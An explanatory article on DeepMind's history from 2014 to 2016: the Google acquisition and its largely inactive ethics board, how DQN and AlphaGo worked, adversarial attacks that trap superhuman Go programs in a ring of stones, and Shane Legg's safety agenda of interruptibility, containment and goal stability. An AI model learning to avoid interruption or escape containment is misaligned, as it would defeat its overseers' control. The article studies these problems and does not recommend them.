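# DeepMind from the Google acquisition to AlphaGo, 2014 to 2016

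## What did Google promise when it bought DeepMind, and what became of the ethics board?

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The founders said from the start that such a system could be dangerous, and when they sold the company they asked for terms that are rare in start-up sales. Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and, by later accounts, to keep the technology out of military use. The board met once, according to the fullest account so far, and the military promise has lapsed.

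Hassabis, who has degrees in computer science and neuroscience, was chief executive. Legg, who thought AGI might threaten humanity, was chief scientist. SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019) recounts that Suleyman began as chief product officer and took charge of applied AI after the sale. Their goal of building AGI was unfashionable. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled that even admitting AGI was possible was still considered fringe in 2022.

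They still found backers. A Medley of Potpourri (2023), an encyclopedia-style text, lists the venture capital firms Horizons Ventures and Founders Fund and the entrepreneurs Scott Banister, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Jaan Tallinn, who helped engineer Skype, invested early and advised the company.

DeepMind's main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The value of a situation is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, which depends on the policy. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the exit. The value of a square three steps from the exit is 97 under a policy that walks straight out, but 90 under a policy that takes ten steps. In many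 versions of the method, the agent estimates these values from experience and shifts its policy toward actions that lead to higher ones. The programmers set the rewards, and the agent finds the way out itself. The method does not depend on anything specific to mazes, which is why DeepMind's founders saw it as a route to a general learner.

### The sale

By January 2014 DeepMind had at least 50 staff and more than $50 million in funding, according to a source cited by TheDomains (2014). Its best-known result, a program that taught itself to play Atari games, had drawn the attention of much larger companies.

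Facebook held serious talks about buying DeepMind in late 2013. The technology site The Information reported the talks at the time of the sale, in an article quoted by TheDomains, and said it was unclear why they had collapsed. Later accounts disagree. A Medley of Potpourri says Facebook ended the negotiations, but Fortune (2026) says Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. If Fortune is right, the founders gave up money to go to Google, which suggests that they cared about the conditions of the sale as well as the price. Musk, already a shareholder, was also interested, and he was alarmed that Google might own the company.

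DeepMind could have stayed independent. Google offered it computing power and a steady flow of cash, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarises a 2019 article by the journalist Hal Hodson in 1843, a magazine from The Economist. Perrigo writes that building AGI takes computing power that only a few technology giants own, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis "than he might like to admit". Needing those computers would make it hard for him to leave, whatever the contract provides.

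Google confirmed the purchase to the technology site Re/code on 26 January 2014 but has never disclosed the price. Re/code put it at $400 million, as quoted in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014), and reported that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had led the deal himself. The Information reported more than $500 million. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, published later in 2014, gave more than $600 million, and tianpan.co (2026), in a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, gives $650 million. Some of the variation may come from confusion between pounds and dollars, since British newspapers reported £400 million, about $660 million at the time. For a staff of 50, these figures come to between $8 million and $13 million per employee, which supports Re/code's description of the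 deal as largely a purchase of talent. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) quoted the company's own description of its work as building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms".

### What Google agreed to

As news of the sale came out on 26 January 2014, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology. DeepMind's founders soon talked about the board openly, and by the end of 2014 Hassabis was describing the work of setting it up. Their statements confirm that the promise existed, but most of what is known about its contents comes from unnamed sources.

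Some researchers thought the ethics board was a vain idea. One, whom Re/code did not name, said that it smacked of self-aggrandizement and that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. That was a reasonable view of the programs of 2014, but it is a weaker objection to setting up a board early, because an owner will more readily give up control of a technology that does not yet exist than of one that already earns money.

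The limit on military use is better supported than most of the other reported terms. Perrigo writes that Hassabis got Google to pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo said in a 2025 interview with Hassabis that the 2014 contract had contained such a term, Hassabis did not dispute it. The founders' public conduct is also consistent with such a pledge. Two of them were among the first to sign a July 2015 open letter urging governments to ban lethal AI weapons, according to a WIRED article that Towson University quotes.

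Perrigo then asked whether the later sale of DeepMind's technology to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, was a compromise. Hassabis said no, because the world had become more dangerous, democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and open models had already made much of the technology available to everyone. He said the principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is a balancing test, so its result can change with circumstances. But the 2014 term, as Perrigo describes it, was a flat ban, which people usually ask for because they expect circumstances to change and want the rule to hold regardless.

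Even a ban that held would have bound only Google. DeepMind published its methods, and anyone could use them. The WIRED article describes a Pentagon-funded contest in 2020 in which a contestant's program, built on a technique that DeepMind had popularised, beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

The most far-reaching of the reported terms also has the weakest sourcing. Hodson's article described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Google and DeepMind signed in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary, it prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". These details, and the judgement that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, all come from one person familiar with the transaction. Neither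 company has published the text. Futurism, also drawing on Hodson's article, said that Hassabis and the original team controlled the board, while 9to5Google called the three founders' membership a rumour.

If Hodson's source described the contract correctly, the board's special power covered only AGI. It would not have applied to a program that plays Atari games or Go, or to an app for hospitals, and no report explains who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. Google could have absorbed DeepMind's work product by product without the board ever taking control. It is also unclear who would have overseen the founders. A board under their control would protect AGI from Google's commercial interests, but the founders themselves had warned that the technology might be dangerous, and their control would not remove that danger.

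### The secret membership

For three years the public knew almost nothing about the board except that it existed. Suleyman said in 2015 that DeepMind wanted to publish the members' names. Hassabis told an interviewer in 2016 that the members were philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and that their names would probably come out "shortly", but in December DeepMind was still refusing to release them, according to Nature World News (2016). Suleyman had just told a technology conference that the company needed the board to oversee its work from within, and that technologists could not stand apart from the social and political consequences of what they built. The closest thing to disclosure was a mention of a partnership in which Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft would share good practice on AI. The Guardian was still asking about the membership in January 2017.

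DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society that October, with outside fellows who included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that this was not the board Google had promised. Gizmodo said it was hard to tell what the promised board had done in the three and a half years since the sale.

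A company might have good reasons to keep board members' names private, such as shielding them from lobbying, but outsiders then can't tell whether the board is doing any work. Mallaby's account, published nine years later, suggests that DeepMind had very little to disclose.

### The meeting at SpaceX and the founding of OpenAI

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) changed what outsiders know about the ethics board. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co. Mallaby says the board met only once, in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk, Google's leaders and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, but the meeting produced no results.

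Mallaby's account of the SpaceX meeting is hard to reconcile with what DeepMind and the press had said earlier. Nature World News, relying on Business Insider, reported that the board was quietly created in 2014, while Silicon Republic dated its first meeting to early 2016. The attendees Mallaby lists, including Musk, Hoffman and the heads of Google, also don't sound much like the panel of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople that Hassabis described. There may have been a second, internal body with the same name, or Hassabis may have been describing a board that DeepMind still hoped to assemble. Mallaby had far better access than the reporters of 2016 and 2017, who were mostly writing about a refusal to answer questions. His access is a good reason to prefer his book on the SpaceX meeting itself, but a weaker reason to conclude that no other group ever met.

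In December 2015, four months after the meeting, Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would compete with Google to build AGI. Mallaby's explanation is that Musk used what the meeting had revealed about DeepMind. If so, the ethics board helped to start a race to build AGI, although it was supposed to make AGI safer.

Musk gave a different account in April 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury Page had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring about a utopia. Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page responded by calling him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital beings. By this account, OpenAI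 exists because of that insult. Fortune's 2026 profile of Hassabis traces OpenAI to an earlier cause, Musk's alarm at the sale of DeepMind.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of non-profit. Altman had therefore suggested a rival to Google more than two months before the SpaceX meeting, so the idea cannot have originated there. Musk could still have learned at the meeting how far DeepMind had got and how little the oversight amounted to, and a quarrel with Page could have given him a motive. The two accounts are compatible, and both come from interested parties. Musk was suing for more than $150 billion in a case that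 depended on why OpenAI was founded, and Mallaby's main source was the head of the company that OpenAI set out to beat.

The email also makes Musk's seat on the board look bad, because by August 2015 he was on a board overseeing Google's AI laboratory while he had a proposal to build a competing one.

OpenAI's planners then proposed much the same safeguard. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the new laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. DeepMind's founders had wanted their own board to have a similar power over AGI, and by then they were seeking it in another form.

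### Project Mario

The replacement plan, which Mallaby describes under the name Project Mario, was for a board of nine. DeepMind would fill three seats, and Alphabet, the holding company that became Google's parent in 2015, would fill another three. The remaining three would go to independent members. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed the votes of at least two independents to outvote the other.

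If Futurism's description of the earlier board is right, DeepMind's founders were trading a board they controlled for one on which they would be a minority. Alphabet, in turn, was giving up an owner's usual right to make the final decision. The three independent members would in practice have decided every dispute, so it would have mattered a great deal how they were appointed and who could remove them.

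The negotiations got as far as a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the full contract, and most of it is usually not binding. Google reversed its position that November. A few weeks later, Suleyman spoke publicly about the need for an ethics board. By then, according to Mallaby's chronology, the original board had met once, sixteen months earlier, and its successor had just fallen through.

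Even without knowing what Google's executives said to one another, an outsider can see a case for Google's position. Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and was covering its costs, but would have held a third of the votes on a board with power over what might become its most valuable technology. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had shown the world in March 2016 how valuable that technology might be. Alphabet's directors also answer to shareholders, who could fairly ask why the company was funding research it did not control. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, made a related point when he left in August 2026 to start an independent public benefit corporation, saying that a team outside a public company has room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Google's one experiment with outsiders had not gone well either, since Musk had taken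 part and was backing a competitor within months.

These were good reasons not to offer the arrangement in the first place, but weaker reasons to withdraw from it, since most of them were just as true when Google was negotiating the term sheet. Some were already true in January 2014, when Google beat Facebook to a deal that included the promise of an ethics board. By 2016 the founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold the company and still needed Google's computers.

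DeepMind's talks about some form of independence lasted more than four years. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet had ended them in late April 2021, after DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security (Fortune, 2025). On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.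 Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, would run the unit as a senior vice president and report to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

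## How did DQN and AlphaGo work, and what did their results show?

In February 2015, a year after the sale, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published a full account of the Atari program that had drawn Google and Facebook to DeepMind. In their Nature paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, they called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. DQN learned to play from the screen image and the score, without being told what the controls did. A paper on AlphaGo followed in Nature eleven months later. AlphaGo also learned partly by trial and error, but it started from records of human games and searched ahead before each move.

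### DQN

DQN uses Q-learning, in which Q is the value of taking a particular action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Mnih and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, at 0.99, so a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay.

Each action gives the agent a chance to correct its estimates. It takes action a in situation s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. Q-learning then computes a target for the value of what it just did:

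target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the value of the best-rated action available in the new situation. Suppose the reward is 1 and the best-rated next action has a value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the agent had valued its action at 8, its estimate was 2.9 too low, and the update raises it part of the way to 10.9. The target uses the best-rated next action even if the agent then takes a different one. To explore, DQN picked its actions at random at first, and still did so one time in ten after the first million frames.

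In a small game, a program could keep all these values in a table. Atari games produce far too many screens for that, so DQN estimated the values with a neural network. The network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one value for each possible action. What it learned on one screen carried over to similar screens.

That carrying over also made training unstable. If an update pushes the estimate for one screen up towards its target of 10.9, the same change to the network may lift the best value of the next, almost identical screen from 10 to 10.5. The target then rises to about 11.4, so the update has raised the target it was meant to approach. Mnih and colleagues named two other causes. Consecutive frames are so alike that the network trains on long runs of near-duplicates, and a small change in the values can change how the agent plays, and therefore the data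 it learns from.

DeepMind used two remedies. Experience replay kept the most recent million frames in memory and trained the network on random batches of 32, so that each batch mixed moments from different stretches of play. The program also calculated its targets with a separate target network, an older copy that it refreshed only at intervals, so a target of 10.9 stayed at 10.9 between refreshes. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched experience replay off.

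The team tested DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same network design and settings for all of them. They scored each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the games and beat the best earlier learning programs on 43. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it.

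"Human-level" is a generous description of DQN's results. The human tester had about two hours of practice on each game, while DQN had about 38 days' worth of play. DeepMind also trained a new network from scratch for every game, so the network that had mastered Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. Only the training method was general, and it failed on Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN did no better than random play. The player has to get through a long series of ladders, jumps and hazards before scoring anything, and an agent that explores by pressing random buttons almost never gets that far. Until it does, Q-learning has no reward to pass back to earlier actions.

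### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, there are roughly 10^360 possible games, compared with about 10^123 in chess. A program therefore has to judge positions without following every line to the end and ignore most legal moves.

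The best earlier Go programs had reached strong amateur level using Monte Carlo tree search. They evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and averaging the results, and they ran more of these simulations for moves that had done well so far. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions.

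DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system, but it was too slow to be useful in a match. It took 55 milliseconds to assess a position, while a simpler version that got 55.4% right took about 5. When AlphaGo played against itself, it won only 5% of games with the slower network against the faster one. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy, which AlphaGo used to play positions out to the end of the game. It predicted only 24.2% of moves but took two millionths of a second to pick one.

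DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network through self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day of this, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate people. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

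The last stage produced a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but the network memorised them. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result, so a network can identify the game and reproduce its result without learning anything about the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that the value network was no longer relying on memorised games.

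### How AlphaGo chose a move

During a game, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations from the current position. Each simulation followed one path through the tree of possible continuations, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to the probability the policy network gave the move, divided by one plus the number of earlier visits. For a move with a probability of 0.4, that quotient starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.1 after three visits. The search therefore explored the policy network's preferred moves early, but continued to favor them only if they produced good results.

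On reaching a new position, AlphaGo assessed it twice. The value network gave an estimate v, and the fast policy played the game out to a result z, which was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A formula combined them:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

DeepMind set λ at 0.5, which gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the playout result. If the value network rated a position 0.6 (an 80% chance of winning) but the quick playout ended in a loss, the combined value was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. One unlucky playout could make a good position look bad, but AlphaGo averaged over many simulations and then chose the move it had visited most.

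The value network was the most novel part of the design, but AlphaGo was weaker with the value network alone than with playouts alone, and much stronger with both. The policy network trained only on human amateurs' games worked better inside the search than the one improved by self-play, and the version of AlphaGo that became famous for inhuman play still used it to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a wider range of good moves, while self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on a single best one.

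AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine with 48 central processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs). A larger version, spread over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan won two of those. Fan had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. The score over all ten games was 8–2, compared with the 5–0 reported in headlines.

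Fan held only the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, so AlphaGo still faced a harder test. One expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) considered AlphaGo a bigger technical advance than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. But the expert thought Deep Blue still had the better result because it had beaten the best human player.

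AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million. Hassabis (2016) reported on each game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match, then lost the fourth and won the fifth after 280 moves.

Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the right side of the board, where professionals would not have considered it. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, AlphaGo rated the move as good even though it predicted that a human would never play it. This was possible because a low probability from the policy network gives a move only a small bonus, so the search visits it rarely at first, but if those few visits go well, the move's high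 average result leads the search to favor it.

Whether move 37 won the game is less clear. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. At the time, though, he said the team had not felt confident towards the end, because the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. One commentator blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made late in the game, when he was short of time.

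In the fourth game AlphaGo held a strong position when Lee, playing white, found move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and went on to play badly, and Lee won after 180 moves. Some of the strange play that followed is to be expected from a program that maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin. Once it rates every move as a probable loss, it does not favour moves that lose by less. That does not explain the mistake at move 79, which AlphaGo made while its position was still good.

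Ten years later, Hassabis and Lee both describe the match as a sign of what was coming. Hassabis writes that he knew "the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science, and he connects AlphaGo to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, and to systems that prove mathematical theorems. The connection to the theorem provers is more direct, because AlphaProof combines a language model with the same kind of search and reinforcement learning, while AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures and did not use tree search. Hassabis also limits his claim for move 37, saying that AlphaGo only found a new strategy within a game and that real invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go. Lee, in a statement on the same page, calls the match "a definitive preview of the AI era" and a "roadmap from the future". DeepMind chose that statement for an anniversary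 article, which does not discuss the game Lee won.

### Was Go really a decade away?

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed a program was at least ten years away from beating a professional. They cited three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 or 2002 would have expired by October 2015, so only the 2014 work, a WIRED article, supports the claim. In that article, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take another ten years. Others had expected the result sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in about four years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, predicted that it would take five years at most.

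The size of the jump depends on how one counts hardware. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |

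We can't fully separate the effect of AlphaGo's methods from that of its hardware, because nobody tested how much Crazy Stone or Zen would have gained from a cluster. AlphaGo on one machine was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, and the big cluster added only 250 more, which suggests that better methods produced much of the lead. But the single machine had eight graphics processors, which Crazy Stone did not use. When DeepMind cut AlphaGo's hardware to the minimum, its rating fell to around 2,200, roughly 300 points above Crazy Stone, though the time limits were not the same.

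Older records have the same problem. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its data mix very different computers, from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs eleven months later. Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) found a sudden rise in chess performance in 2008 that coincided with a jump in hardware and involved no deep learning.

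DeepMind also put about twenty people on the project, while one or two people at Facebook were building a rival program. Facebook's program and Zen both improved quickly around the start of 2016 because their developers added neural networks. The evidence suggests that AlphaGo arrived a few years ahead of the trend, and that much of the surprise was how much a large company was willing to spend on a board game.

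The result also bore on a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought one group with a new insight could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many organisations to advance together, trading specialised parts. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) took the match as evidence for his view, because DeepMind had overtaken the makers of commercial Go programs without buying anything from them. He also argued that machines pass through the human range very quickly, and joked that AI had been roughly level with the best human players for "a week in late January".

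Yudkowsky went further after AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games and passed human level after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed how simple it was, with one network doing work that had previously taken two. Hanson replied that he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool that beat people at particular tasks. Computer science already had many such tools, including ones for sorting lists, and he argued that all of them together had come nowhere near general intelligence.

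Yudkowsky was right that DeepMind did not need its competitors' parts, but it did need their ideas. Tree search and networks that predict human moves both came before AlphaGo, and rivals were already combining the two. Hanson's reply also suggests a limit to the Go results, since fast progress in a game with fixed rules and an automatic score is little evidence about tasks that have neither.

Yudkowsky's figure of a week in January covers only the very top of the human range. For the whole range, from beginner to superhuman level, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that AI took more than thirty years, ending in 2017. Scott Alexander's *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, which discusses the same data, describes fairly gradual progress followed by a big leap with AlphaGo. Forecasters could have used the decades of progress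 as a warning, but could not have predicted the year from it.

### Later attacks on Go programs

During the match, Yudkowsky argued that people should stop trying to spot AlphaGo's errors, because a professional who preferred a different move was almost certainly wrong. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated his essay, and suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs". He expected to know more in a few years, once there were Go programs whose superiority nobody could doubt.

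Those programs were later built, and they had bugs too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program in the AlphaGo Zero tradition that is far stronger than any human. They trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other leading programs, and skilled human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

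Self-play is a likely explanation. A program that trains against itself gets very good at the positions that it and its copies tend to create. Neither side has much reason to build such a ring, so the program gets little practice at judging rings, and thousands more hours of self-play may never expose the fault. Ratings do not expose it either, because they come from games against opponents who are trying to play well. An Elo score is therefore a poor guide to how a program will do against somebody who has studied its weaknesses, though it is a good guide to results against ordinary opponents.

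The fault has been hard to repair. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

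## What safety research did DeepMind do under Shane Legg?

DeepMind's best-known safety paper from these years is a mathematical study of how people can interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption, using a warehouse robot as an example. It appeared in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, had named interruption as a research priority six months earlier. He had warned about advanced AI since before the company existed, and had firm views on which safety problems researchers could study early and which would have to wait until they better understood how AGI would work.

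### Legg's views and priorities

On 31 October 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg lectured on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a million billion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning. Many groups would then be building brain-like systems, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. A program of almost human ability might suddenly become superintelligent on one of these supercomputers, with unpredictable results. Legg expected there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning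 a framework that keeps an AI safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

Legg did not conclude that people should delay building AGI until they had such a theory. In a blog post that August, later quoted on the forum LessWrong under the title *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he disagreed with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As Legg understood it, the institute thought only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce a safe AGI. He thought "betting on one horse" would almost certainly fail, and proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the work would turn to making its design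 as safe as possible.

The plan depends on someone noticing when serious progress has begun, and on having enough time left to act. In a lecture two months later, Legg described many competing groups and a jump in ability that might come without warning, which gives reason to doubt both. A parent organisation could slow down only its own teams.

In 2011 Legg answered a LessWrong writer's questions about the risks of AI. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He told TIME in 2023 that he had first arrived at the 2028 date more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and hadn't changed his mind. Most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast until 2023, when two of the best known, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, changed their own forecasts to predict human-level AI within five to twenty years.

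Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI if people built it badly, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He expected human engineers to take the first system well past human level, after which it would probably start to improve itself. Its self-improvement might be very fast, or it might stall because extra computing power added less and less intelligence.

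The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly prove one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were already worth studying, but that an abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". One reader objected that people can study a class of designs, check that it is safe and only then build within it. DeepMind's interruptibility paper later gave this objection some support by proving results about whole families of learning methods before AGI existed.

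Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

When asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it had understood from one game to another. Four years later, DQN learned a wide range of games from raw perception but did not transfer what it had learned between them.

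After the sale to Google, Legg turned down a follow-up interview because DeepMind was not talking to the media. He spoke publicly in December 2015 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, during a symposium on the effects of AI on society. The programme, in CSER's *NIPS 2015*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, puts him on a panel about what research was worth starting at once in case the quest for human-level AI succeeded. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, recorded his recommendations:

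- goal-system stability, or making sure that a system keeps its intended goals as it changes
- interruptibility
- containment, which means running a system where it cannot affect the outside world
- turning thought experiments about superintelligence, such as those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, into precise problems

All four are problems that researchers can work on without knowing how to build AGI. Legg said that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". According to Krakovna, he meant that the dangers were not imminent in the way the media suggested, but that the research problems deserved more thought and money. His reason for starting early was that "Being prepared ahead of time is better" than looking for answers once you need them (Conn 2015, *The AI Wars*).

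Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that this uncertainty also means nobody can rule out general AI in twenty years. Shanahan's reply is enough to justify some early research, which Ng did not really oppose. Ng said he was glad other people were doing it.

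### The safety group

Legg told TIME that he also talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed, and watched how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

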